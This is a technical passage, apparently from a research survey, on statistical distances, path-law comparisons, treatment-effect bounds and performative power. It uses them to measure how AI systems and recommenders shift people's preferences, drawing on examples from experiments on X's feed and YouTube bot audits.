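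Wasserstein-1 can be close to zero even when a population has changed in an obvious way. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) includes an example in which people start out evenly spread between 0 and 1 and then gather around $n$ evenly spaced points, with density $1 + \sin(2\pi n x)$. For ten clusters, Wasserstein-1 is 0.016, and it approaches zero as the number of clusters grows, because nobody has to move far to join one. Total variation stays at 0.32. If an AI system sorted a population into many small camps with slightly different views, a researcher would need total variation or a narrow kernel to detect the camps.

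### Estimating the measures from samples

With five positions and a large survey, researchers can estimate any of these measures from the observed shares. An infinite value, however, may only mean that the sample missed a rare view. If 1% of people under an AI system are at −2, a random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of including none of them.

Small samples also make distances look too large. If two groups of 15 people both come from the baseline distribution, the Wasserstein-1 distance between them will average about 0.43 steps, almost half the true distance for policy A. With 350 people in each group, it will average about 0.09. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares language models with survey respondents, uses groups of such different sizes. It reports 95% confidence intervals calculated by resampling the respondents, which show how much an estimate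 varies but don't remove the upward bias. Randomly reassigning people to the two groups would show how large a distance to expect by chance.

Maximum mean discrepancy has an advantage here because its square has an unbiased estimate. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) calculates this estimate by adding the average similarity within each sample and subtracting twice the average similarity between them. When the distributions are the same, the estimates average zero, so some are negative.

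Differences between preference vectors with continuous values are harder to estimate. Two samples will almost never share a vector, so the total variation between the observed samples is 1 even if the AI system has no effect. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that this estimate does not in general converge to the true value as the samples grow. Estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence can converge, but arbitrarily slowly, and they become harder to compute as the number of features increases.

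Wasserstein-1 can take far more data to estimate than maximum mean discrepancy. *Estimating Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst-case rate for Wasserstein-1, at which the expected error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the sample size and $d$, the number of features, is at least 3. At that rate, halving the error with ten features takes about a thousand times as many people. The error of maximum mean discrepancy with a bounded kernel shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ for any number of features, so halving it takes four times as many people.

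### Small moves, large moves and rare views

Suppose everyone is at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. One AI system moves everyone by 1 point. Another moves 1% of people to 100 and leaves the rest alone. Wasserstein-1 is 1 in both cases because it measures only the average movement here. Total variation is 1 for the first system and 0.01 for the second, and the energy distance is 2 and 0.02, respectively.

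Total variation and the energy distance are therefore poor choices for detecting the radicalisation of a small group. Wasserstein-1 is better, but it can't distinguish radicalising a few people from slightly shifting everyone. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences relative to the baseline rise sharply when a rare view becomes more common. But they don't depend on whether that view is extreme, so a new taste for an obscure kind of music could raise them just as much.

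These ratio-based measures also respond to concentration. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with a baseline in which ten options are equally popular. In preference terms, one system gives 60% of people the same favourite and divides the rest equally among four other options, while another divides everyone equally among five options. Total variation from the baseline is 0.5 for both, but Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.08 for the first system and 0.69 for the second.

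The choice of measure can affect how long a shift seems to last, so two researchers with the same data could disagree about whether it has worn off. Suppose an AI system has given everyone the same $n$ preferences. After the system is switched off, one randomly chosen preference at a time changes to a random one of $2^n$ possible values. Gibbs and Su describe a mathematically identical process, for which Su proved how long the distribution takes to approach complete randomness. It takes at most $n \log n$ steps when measured by total variation, $2n \log n$ by Kullback–Leibler and $n^2 \log 2$ by chi-squared. For 20 preferences, that is roughly 60, 120 and 277 steps.

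### Letting the representation guide the choice

Kanwal and Tran's advice to match the measure to the representation also covers rankings. Kendall's tau compares two rankings based on the number of pairs of items they put in a different order. Kanwal and Tran suggest it for measuring conflict between the layers of one person's preferences, but the number of reversed pairs could also serve as the ground distance between a person's induced and counterfactual rankings.

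*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses Wasserstein-1 because most survey answers have an order, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Refusing to answer has no place in that order, so the paper leaves refusals out of the distance and compares them separately. If the answers have no order, as with favourite musical genres, one can set the ground distance between any two different answers to 1. Wasserstein-1 then equals total variation, because both measure the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

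The representation should also include which preferences people hold together. If half of a population backs both of two policies and the other half backs neither, a system could lead everyone to back exactly one while support for each policy stays at 50%. Comparing the answers to each question separately would show no change. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that this matters when language models imitate survey respondents. A model trained on text from particular groups came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but a model that was only told which group to imitate was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions.

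However, the representation often doesn't determine which measure to use. The five positions in the example have a clear order, which is a reason to use a ground distance or a kernel. But policy A's score is 1.3 times as high as policy B's with Wasserstein-1 and twice as high with the energy distance, while policy B scores higher with a narrow kernel.

Real data can produce similar disagreements. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested how well language models reproduce the distribution of American opinions on economic questions with four ordered answers. They compared the models with a reference that gives each answer the same probability. Models without the final training to act as assistants beat this reference in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. For one of them, Olmo-3-32B, the average total variation was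 slightly worse than the reference's (0.274 compared with 0.271), while its Wasserstein distance was 24% lower. The probability it misplaced was often on answers close to the correct ones.

Combining measures still requires choosing how to weight them. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances with equal weights, which is a judgement about how much the order of answers should matter. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the choice of distance open, and say that it depends on normative commitments as well as empirical assumptions.

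For ordered positions, Wasserstein-1 is a reasonable default because it is finite on any bounded scale and its units are steps on that scale. Reporting total variation as well gives the minimum share of people whose preferences changed. If the main concern is that a rare and dangerous view will spread, reporting the share of people who hold that view under each policy is clearer than relying on a divergence that reacts to every rare view.

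## How can whole histories of preference change be compared?

The simplest way to compare whole histories is to measure the distance between preferences every week and add up the results. Kanwal and Tran's formula does this with average preferences, and one could do the same with total variation or Wasserstein-1. But the sum can be zero even if an AI system has changed how everyone's preferences develop.

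Suppose half of a population prefers music and half prefers politics. Under the baseline policy, nobody's favourite ever changes. Under the AI system, a new coin flip decides each person's favourite every week. Over two weeks, the path laws are:

| Favourite in weeks 1 and 2 | Baseline | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| music → music | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| music → politics | 0 | 0.25 |
| politics → music | 0 | 0.25 |
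| politics → politics | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In each week, half the population prefers music under either policy, so every weekly distance is zero. Total variation between the path laws is 0.5 over two weeks and $1 - 2^{1-T}$ over $T$ weeks. For ten weeks it is 0.998, because very few people get the same result from ten coin flips in a row. Surveying different people each week would never reveal this difference, however large the surveys, so researchers have to follow the same people over time.

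If the ground distance between two paths is the sum of their weekly distances, the Wasserstein distance between path laws is at least the sum of the weekly Wasserstein distances, because any pairing of whole paths also pairs the preference states within each week. A positive sum therefore shows that the path laws differ.

### When a small early tilt settles the outcome

Wasserstein-1 does detect the coin flips when applied to whole paths. If the distance between the two favourites is 1, it gives 0.5 over two weeks. But it can miss a difference in how early people's final preferences become predictable.

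*Fundamental Properties of Process Distances* (Backhoff Veraguas, Beiglböck and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that translates easily to political views on a scale from −1 to +1. Under the AI system, half the population is at +0.01 in the first week and +1 in the second, and the other half is at −0.01 and then −1. Under the baseline, everyone is at 0 in the first week, and in the second, half move to +1 and half to −1.

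The optimal coupling pairs people who end up in the same place. The positions within each pair differ by 0.01 in the first week and not at all in the second, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Yet under the AI system, an observer could predict where each person will end up from a barely measurable tilt in the first week, which would be impossible under the baseline.

The coupling hides this by using hindsight. It pairs a person at 0 with someone at +0.01 because both will later be at +1, which nobody could have known in the first week. The *adapted Wasserstein distance*, also called the nested distance, allows only couplings that do not look ahead:

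$$\mathcal{AW}(P,Q) = \min_{\substack{\text{couplings that do}\\ \text{not look ahead}}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(X_t, Y_t)\right].$$

Here $X$ is a path under the baseline and $Y$ is a path under the AI system. A coupling does not look ahead if, for every $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(Y_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_T) = \mathbb{P}(Y_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_t),$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped. In other words, the rest of one path must not help to determine the present position on the other. Mathematicians call these couplings "bicausal".

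With two time points, there is an equivalent formula that is easier to use. Backhoff and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{AW}(P,Q) = \min_{\text{couplings of } X_1, Y_1} \mathbb{E}\left[d(X_1,Y_1) + W_1(P_{X_1}, Q_{Y_1})\right],$$

where $P_{X_1}$ and $Q_{Y_1}$ are the distributions of second-week preferences, given those in the first week. In the example, any pair is 0.01 apart in the first week. One of them will then certainly move to a particular end of the scale, while the other has an even chance of reaching either end. The Wasserstein distance between these two forecasts is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = 1$, so the adapted distance is 1.01. With a tilt of $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.01, the ordinary distance is $\varepsilon$ and the adapted distance is $1+\varepsilon$. As the tilt shrinks, the ordinary distance disappears, but the adapted distance stays above 1.

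The two distances also differ for the coin flips once there are more than two weeks. Over ten weeks, the ordinary distance is about 3.8, because each person under the AI system can be paired with someone who always has the favourite that comes up most often in the ten flips. The adapted distance is 4.5, because the paired favourites can match in the first week but have a 50% chance of a mismatch in each of the other nine.

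### What early lock-in means

A large gap between the adapted and ordinary distances is a sign that people's present preferences predict their future ones better under one policy than under the other. The distance is symmetric, so it doesn't show which policy has the more predictable outcomes. In the coin-flip example, it is the baseline. If it is the AI system, the system may be locking people in early.

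Lock-in matters to anyone who has to act before the outcome is known. Suppose a counselling service can counsel half the population after the first week and wants to reach those who will end up at −1. Under the AI system it can choose exactly those people, but under the baseline half of its sessions will go to people who end up at +1. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025) explain in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* that in many such decision problems, the best achievable results under two processes differ by at most a constant times the adapted distance. The ordinary Wasserstein distance gives no such bound.

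However, an early tilt that predicts the outcome need not cause it. The AI system might have brought out a disposition that people already had. The baseline might also look open only because researchers did not record what determined its outcomes, such as personality or the views of friends. *A Probabilistic View on the Adapted Wasserstein Distance* (Beiglböck, Pflügl and Schrott, 2024) defines the distance for processes that come with a record of the information available at each time, which can include more than the path itself. Two processes with the same probability distribution over paths can then count as different. Adding a personality test to the first survey could therefore change the measured lock-in, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

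### Comparing the order of changes with signatures

The signature kernel measures similarity between paths. Researchers can use it in the maximum mean discrepancy, as they would use a Gaussian kernel for single preference states. *The Signature Kernel* (Lee and Oberhauser, 2023) describes how to construct it.

The construction begins by joining a person's successive preference states with straight lines to form a continuous path $x$. The *signature* of the path is a list of numbers arranged in levels. Level one contains the total change in each preference. Level two contains, for each ordered pair of preferences $i$ and $j$, the iterated integral

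$$\int_{0<s<t<T} dx^i(s)\,dx^j(t),$$

which measures how far changes in $i$ came before changes in $j$. Level $m$ does the same for every ordered sequence of $m$ preferences. The signature kernel multiplies the matching entries of two signatures and adds up the products.

Suppose one person's interest in music rises from 0 to 1, and then their interest in politics does the same, while another person's interests rise in the opposite order. Both people start and finish with the same interests, so their level-one entries are equal. At level two, the entry for "music, then politics" is 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, and the entry for "politics, then music" is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The kernel up to level two is 4.5 between either path and itself, and 3.5 between the two different paths. If everyone under the baseline follows one path and everyone under the AI system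 follows the other, the squared discrepancy is $4.5 + 4.5 - 2 \cdot 3.5 = 2$.

The signature does not depend on when or how fast someone moves along a path. It also cancels any movement that is later retraced, so a person who becomes radicalised and returns by the same route has the same signature as someone who never changed. Adding time as an extra coordinate solves both problems. The starting point doesn't affect the signature either, so researchers need to add it separately if the groups might have started with different preferences.

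Chevyrev and Oberhauser (2018), in *Signature Moments to Characterize Laws of Stochastic Processes*, prove that the signature discrepancy is a metric on path laws if one includes time in the path and scales down large signatures to keep the kernel bounded. But the discrepancy has the same weakness as the ordinary Wasserstein distance. Their results imply that, for preferences with finitely many features, the discrepancy between the locked-in and open processes goes to zero as the early tilt goes to zero. Beiglböck and colleagues note that "higher-rank" signatures, which also account for forecasts of the rest of the path, avoid this problem.

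### How often signature tests miss a difference

Chevyrev and Oberhauser tested the method on two random walks of 100 steps. In the simple walk, every step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the path-dependent walk, every third step is the product of the two before it. Each step is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so looking at the steps one at a time cannot distinguish the two walks.

They drew 50 paths from each process, repeated this 1,000 times and compared three kernels. A Gaussian kernel that treated each path as a list of 101 numbers did not distinguish the walks. A signature kernel applied directly to the paths showed a slight difference, but it was too small to distinguish from the differences that arose when paths were randomly reassigned to the two groups. A signature kernel that first compared positions with a Gaussian kernel separated the walks almost completely, even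 after the researchers deleted up to a fifth of each path's observations.

A distance between the walks' positions after three steps would have been enough to tell them apart, so this test doesn't show that whole histories are needed. The steps have the same distribution in both walks, but the positions do not. After three steps, the path-dependent walk is at +3 a quarter of the time and at −1 otherwise, while the simple walk is equally likely to be above or below zero.

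Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025), in *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, found that signature tests can easily miss large differences. They simulated two processes with no average trend, one of which fluctuated 50% more than the other. With 128 paths per group, the test missed the difference 72.6% or 85.8% of the time, depending on how they estimated the discrepancy. This happened because the signature's first level, which reflects average change and was the same for both processes, dominated the result. Higher levels reflected the difference but had little weight, because signature entries shrink rapidly from one level to the next.

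Multiplying all the paths by 3, which gives the higher levels more weight, reduced the error rates to 2.0% and 6.6%. In another example, two processes ended with nearly the same mean and variance but different skewness. The test missed the difference 94.6% of the time, and rescaling alone didn't help. Standardising the paths, adding a delayed copy of each and applying a Gaussian kernel to the positions reduced this rate to 28.8%, and then rescaling reduced it to 21.0%. False alarms stayed at around 5% throughout.

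Because of the effect of scaling, the result depends on the units, so measuring preferences from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 could change whether the test finds a difference. Alden and colleagues recommend choosing the scale with one part of the data and running the test on the rest. The choice of estimator can matter just as much. In one case in *Expected Signature Kernels for Rough Paths* (2025), the standard estimator detects a complete reversal of a process's orientation no more often than it raises false alarms, while a less variable estimator of the same discrepancy can detect it every time.

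### Splitting the Kullback–Leibler divergence by week

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between path laws has a useful property: it is a sum of contributions from each step. The probability of a path is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the history so far. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which gives the *chain rule*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_1\,\|\,P_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)\right].$$

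Each term compares what happens next under the AI system ($Q$) and under the baseline ($P$) to people with the same history. Adding up weekly snapshots would ignore that history.

Suppose the recommender offers only politics after a user has clicked on politics, while the baseline always offers one item of each kind. The first click has the same distribution under both, so it contributes nothing to the total. The 73% of users whose first click is on music also contribute nothing in the second round, because they face the same choice under both. The other 27% choose politics with certainty under the recommender and with a probability of 73% under the baseline, which contributes $\log(1/0.73)$, or 0.31, for each of them. The total is $0.27 \times 0.31$, or about 0.084. The chain rule therefore shows when the recommender changed people's preferences and whose preferences it changed.

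The divergence can still be infinite, as in the coin-flip example, where the AI system produces changes of favourite that never happen without it. That is the divergence of the histories with AI from the baseline. In the reverse direction, each week after the first adds $\log 2$, so the total for ten weeks is $9 \log 2 \approx 6.2$. Total variation is almost at its maximum by then, but the reverse divergence keeps growing.

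The chain rule also gives an upper limit on the divergence between preference paths, and this limit requires no model of how people change. If people with the same history respond in the same way to the same item, whichever policy chose it, the probabilities of their responses cancel in the divergence between whole interactions. What remains depends only on the differences between the policies' choices, and the divergence between preference paths cannot exceed it. A company could therefore estimate the limit from its system's logs and the probabilities with which each policy chooses items. However, the limit is often too high to be useful. If the baseline picks one of ten items at random and the system always picks a particular one, each step adds $\log 10$, or 2.3, even if neither policy affects anyone's preferences. If the baseline is to do nothing, the limit is infinite as soon as the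 system acts.

A small KL divergence can rule out substantial lock-in. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. *Computational methods for adapted optimal transport* (2022) shows that total variation limits adapted distances if preferences are on a bounded scale. Adapted total variation is the smallest probability that two paired paths differ when the coupling cannot use future information. Acciaio and colleagues showed that it is at most $2T-1$ times ordinary total variation, and that this constant is the best possible. Over ten weeks ($T=10$), a divergence of 0.0002 limits total variation to 0.01 and adapted total variation to 0.19.

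### What each comparison costs

The table applies these measures to three examples: the coin flips over two weeks, the early tilt of 0.01, and a one-unit shift that everyone makes a week later than under the baseline. The last column shows the factor by which researchers would need to increase the number of people to halve the estimation error in the worst case, for one preference on a continuous scale over ten weeks.

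| Measure | Coin flips | Early tilt | One week later | People needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weekly Wasserstein-1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 times |
| Total variation on paths | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No general rate |
| Kullback–Leibler on paths, from baseline | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | No general rate |
| Wasserstein-1 on paths | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | About 1,000 times |
| Adapted Wasserstein | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1 | About 2,000 times |
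| Signature discrepancy, without time | Above 0 | Near 0 | 0 | 4 times |

The Wasserstein distances need so much data because each additional week has the same effect as adding more features. Backhoff and colleagues show that with $d \geq 3$ features and $T$ time points, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/(dT)}$ for both the ordinary and the adapted distance. For three preferences over ten weeks, halving the error could take about a billion ($2^{30}$) times as many people. With a bounded kernel, the signature discrepancy keeps the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of other maximum mean discrepancies even over many weeks, but Alden and colleagues' results show that this rate doesn't guarantee a reliable test with 128 paths.

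The adapted distance is also difficult to estimate, because on a continuous scale no two people in a sample are likely to have exactly the same preferences in the first week. Each first-week value is then followed by only one recorded future, so first-week preferences appear to determine all later ones, whatever the true process is. If this happens in both samples, every coupling satisfies the rule against looking ahead, and the adapted distance between the samples equals the ordinary distance.

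Backhoff and colleagues solve this problem by rounding each preference to the centre of its grid cell, with smaller cells for larger samples. For 1,000 people, one preference on a scale from 0 to 1 and two time points, the cells are 0.1 wide, so rounding would usually erase a tilt of 0.01. Survey questions with a few fixed answers don't need a grid because many people give the same answer.

Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed:

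- **Added noise:** Larsson, Park and Wiesel (2025), in *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance*, obtain an error proportional to $N^{-1/2}$ by adding Gaussian noise to the paths, provided that extreme values are rare enough. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide a tilt of 0.01 almost entirely: the noisy first-week position would predict the outcome correctly only 54% of the time.
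- **Smoothness:** Acciaio and colleagues' rate depends on how smooth the probability density of the paths is. For one preference over ten weeks and a density with ten well-behaved derivatives, halving the error takes about ten times as many people. Lock-in caused by a tiny tilt is the opposite of smooth.
- **No memory:** Backhoff and colleagues get drastically better estimates if the next preference state depends only on the present one. On X, however, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so the present state would have to include these accounts as well as political attitudes.

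Memory also affects the computing time. *Nested Sinkhorn Divergence To Compute The Nested Distance* (Pichler and Weinhardt, 2021) describes a method that represents each process as a tree of possible histories. It works backwards from the end, solving a small optimisation problem for every pair of histories of the same length. With memory, if preferences can go one of two ways at each of ten steps, there are about 350,000 such problems. If there is no memory and preferences have five possible positions, there are only 25 per step. Pichler and Weinhardt also save time by solving each problem approximately.

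The measures also treat delays differently. Suppose everyone's interest in politics rises from 0 to 1, in week 3 in the counterfactual and in week 8 under the AI system. Both Wasserstein distances between path laws are 5, one for each week of delay. Total variation is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, as they would be for a one-week delay. The signature discrepancy is zero if the paths don't include time as a coordinate. If they do, it is positive and its size depends on the units of time. Ignoring timing may be reasonable if an AI tutor brings forward an interest that students would have developed anyway. It would be a mistake to ignore it if an app introduced children to gambling five years early.

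### Use in research on preferences

Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues (2022), and the experiments on chatbots and X's feed do not use an adapted distance or a signature kernel. The closest application is in medicine, where *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus, 2026) uses a signature discrepancy to penalise treatment plans when a model's predictions of how patients will respond are likely to be wrong. The penalty led to better treatment plans than existing methods in simulations, and it detected prediction errors on data from intensive care units. The same calculation could compare preference paths under an AI system and a baseline if researchers had repeated measurements of the same people under each policy. The experiment with relationship-seeking AI systems collected such data.

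## Should the comparison be made person by person or across the population?

A whole population can swap scores as Ana and Ben did. Suppose half of a recommender's users would stay at −1 on a political scale under the baseline policy and the other half at +1, and the recommender moves each half to the other half's position. The distance between the actual and counterfactual populations is then 0, but the average distance between users and their counterfactual selves is 2.

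### Why the population distance is never the larger one

The Wasserstein-1 distance cannot exceed the average personal distance. To see why, let $x_u$ be person $u$'s preference state under the baseline and $y_u$ the same person's state under the AI system. The average personal distance among $n$ people is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d(x_u, y_u)\right].$$

Now pick a person at random, and call their two states $X$ and $Y$. Over many such picks, $X$ follows the population's distribution under the baseline, $P$, and $Y$ follows its distribution under the AI system, $Q$. The pair is therefore a coupling of $P$ and $Q$, and its average distance is $D$. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so

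$$W_1(P,Q) \leq D.$$

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use the same argument, which they describe as mapping each participant to themselves.

On a one-dimensional scale, the two distances are equal if the AI system keeps people in the order they would otherwise have had, which economists call rank preservation. The swap produces such a large gap between the distances because it reverses that order completely. A large Wasserstein distance therefore means that people changed a lot, but they can also change a lot when it is small.

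### What experiments reveal about the missing pairs

Nobody lives through both trajectories, so the personal distance can't be measured directly. A randomised experiment shows how preferences are distributed with and without the AI system, but not which person in one distribution corresponds to which in the other. However, *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the average of any function of a person's two outcomes must lie between its smallest and largest values over all couplings, which are the possible ways of pairing the two distributions. For the personal distance, the smallest value is the Wasserstein-1 distance. On a line, the largest comes from pairing people in opposite order, with the leftmost under one policy matched to the rightmost under the other. In the swap, the range is 0 to 2.

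For a yes-or-no opinion, the limits follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If a share $p$ of people would hold the opinion under the baseline and a share $q$ under the AI system, the share who would hold it under both is between $\max(0, p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$.

The experiment on X's feed shows how wide the resulting range can be. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues found that 19.6% of those who stayed on it called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. Between 0% and 19.6% of people would have said so on both feeds. The share whose answer depended on the feed is therefore between 5.6% and 44.8%, ignoring sampling error. At the lower end, the algorithm moved 5.6% of people towards that view and nobody away from it, while at the upper end it moved 25.2% towards it and 19.6%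 away.

Among people who had been using the algorithm, the shares were 23.4% for those who kept it and 22.4% for those who switched it off, which is not a significant difference. Even without a significant average effect, the feed could have changed the answers of anywhere from 1.0% to 45.8% of these participants.

For preferences on a scale, the Makarov bounds limit the share of people who moved in a given direction. Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of people at or to the left of position $t$ under the baseline, and $F_1(t)$ the share under the AI system. Let $\theta$ be the share of people whom the AI system leaves at or to the left of their counterfactual position. Fava (2024), in *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, gives the bounds as

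$$\max_t\{F_1(t)-F_0(t)\} \;\leq\; \theta \;\leq\; 1+\min_t\{F_1(t)-F_0(t)\}.$$

The lower bound holds because any increase in the number of people to the left of a point, compared with the counterfactual, requires at least that many people to have crossed it from the right. In the five-position example, policy B raises the share at −2 from 10% to 30%, so at least 20% of people moved left. By symmetry, at least 20% moved right, although the average didn't change. In the swap, the two distributions are identical, so the bounds are 0 and 1, which rules nothing out.

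The Makarov bounds apply to one threshold at a time. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) points out that a curve drawn through the bounds at every threshold is not a possible distribution of individual effects, because it has the wrong average. Anyone who wants the average personal distance should instead calculate it from the couplings that make it smallest and largest.

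### Narrowing the range with a first survey

Data collected about people before the experiment can narrow these ranges, because it rules out many couplings. Suppose researchers in the swap had recorded each user's starting position. Among users who started at −1, everyone in the control group is still at −1 and everyone in the treated group is at +1. Pairing any control user with any treated user who started at the same position therefore gives a distance of 2. The same is true of users who started at +1, so the range shrinks from 0–2 to exactly 2.

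Less reliable information also helps. If 10% of each group had ended up on the opposite side from the rest of the group under each policy, the range would be 1.6 to 2. But starting positions don't help if everyone starts in the same place, as when Ana and Ben both began at 5. Researchers would then need something else that predicts where people will end up.

If a first survey on X had shown that only a third of participants would ever call the Trump investigations unacceptable, the upper limit would fall from 44.8% to about 22%. Within that third, 59% would hold the view on one feed and 76% on the other, which means many of them would have to hold it on both.

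Fava offers a practical way to use many pieces of information about each person at once. The method subtracts a number $s(X)$, which depends on the person's characteristics $X$, from both their treated and untreated outcomes. This doesn't change the difference between the two outcomes. The researcher uses data from half of the participants to fit an $s$ that separates the treated and untreated distributions as much as possible, then calculates the bounds from the other half. If $s$ is poorly fitted, the bounds are wider but still valid.

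Fava applied the method to five trials of small loans that had reported no average effect. The minimum share of people who would have been better off without the loan ranged from 2.8% to 26.0% across the trials, and the minimum share who benefited from it ranged from 2.9% to 26.1%. Experiments on preferences could use the same method if they survey people beforehand.

### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues turn the average personal distance into a measure of what a firm could do. They define a firm's *performative power* over a population of $n$ people as

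$$\text{power} = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d(z_u, z_u^f)\right].$$

Here $z_u$ is some data about person $u$ as things stand, and $z_u^f$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $f$, such as deploying a new ranking algorithm. The supremum (sup) picks out the action available to the firm that changes people the most. The data could be the videos someone makes, the hours they spend watching a certain kind of content, or their preference state.

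Since performative power is a maximum, the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. The average personal distance for that action is still unobservable, but Wasserstein-1 is a lower bound on that distance. On a numerical scale, the difference between group averages is also a lower bound. If a firm could replace the baseline in the five-position example with policy A, its power over these preferences would be at least 0.9 steps, regardless of which people moved.

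Hardt and colleagues' estimate uses the order in which a platform displays items. They consider swapping the first and second items for every viewer, and measure how much this changes the probability that a viewer chooses the item that was originally first. The absolute value of the average change cannot exceed the average absolute change, so the absolute value of the average is a lower bound on performative power. Their figures come from Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the average click rate in the second slot.

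Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment to obtain such a bound for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their Google and Bing results each time they searched, about 57,000 times in total over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes, moving the result down reduced clicks on it by 66%.

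These numbers measure power over clicks. Rearranging a page changes people's clicks within seconds, which leaves little time for their preferences to change, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues attribute the effect to things like limited attention and trust in the ranking. To bound a firm's power over preferences, researchers would have to measure preferences as the outcome, as the experiment on X did. Hardt and colleagues also treat power and harm as separate concepts, so a large value would not prove harm. They see performative power as a way to identify situations that deserve investigation.

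Estimating a platform's power over everyone from its effects on individuals requires assuming *no interference*, meaning that what the platform shows one person doesn't affect another. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) considers this assumption reasonable for clicks on search advertisements over a short period, because users generally don't see each other's clicks. The assumption is much less plausible for political opinions on a social network.

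In a model where people adapt to a firm's decision rule, Hardt and colleagues show that the firm has the most power when it can personalise the rule, because it can then push each person as far as they are willing to go. A personalised system can also push people in different directions, which is when population distances are least informative about personal change. The lower bounds from experiments may therefore be furthest below the true value for the most personalised systems.

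### The trap of independent draws

Comparing each person under the AI system with a random person under the baseline, or each simulated user with a separate simulation of the baseline, gives a positive average distance even if the AI system has no effect. This average is $\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y)$, with $X$ and $Y$ drawn independently. It is easy to calculate, but it has the same flaw as the engagement measure with a random baseline.

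The table shows how misleading this can be in the five-position example. The second column gives the range of average personal distances consistent with the data.

| Policy | Possible personal distance | Independent draws | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline itself | 0 to 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Everyone driven to the centre | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Policy A (most people one step right) | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.36 | 0.50 |
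| Policy B (polarisation) | 0.7 to 2.3 | 1.64 | 0.25 |

With independent draws, the baseline is at a distance of 1.2 from itself. A system that drives everyone to the centre scores 0.8, so it appears to change people less than a system that does nothing. Its score is lower because the measure includes the diversity of the population, all of which this system has removed from one side of the comparison.

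The energy distance corrects this by subtracting the average distance between two random people under each policy. For the baseline, this gives $2 \times 1.2 - 1.2 - 1.2 = 0$. For the system that drives everyone to the centre, it gives $2 \times 0.8 - 1.2 - 0 = 0.4$. However, the energy distance compares populations, so it is still zero for the swap.

Simulations can compare individuals while avoiding the trap. Researchers can run each simulated user many times under both policies, calculate the Wasserstein distance between that user's two distributions of outcomes, and then average over users. The result is zero if the system has no effect and 2 in the swap example. They could also run each user once per policy with the same random numbers, so that any difference comes from the policy. But when chance affects how someone's preferences develop, which random events to hold fixed is a modeling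 choice, and different choices can give different distances for the same person.

### How audits and experiments form their pairs

Researchers can't copy a person, but they can give several automated accounts, or bots, the same viewing history. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) took real histories of 120 videos from a panel of American desktop users. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one always picking the top video in the sidebar, one picking at random from the sidebar and one picking at random from the homepage.

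The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. In the paper's regression, the constant term for this gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total, so a random sample of 125 histories would have contained one or two. The researchers therefore deliberately included more of them.

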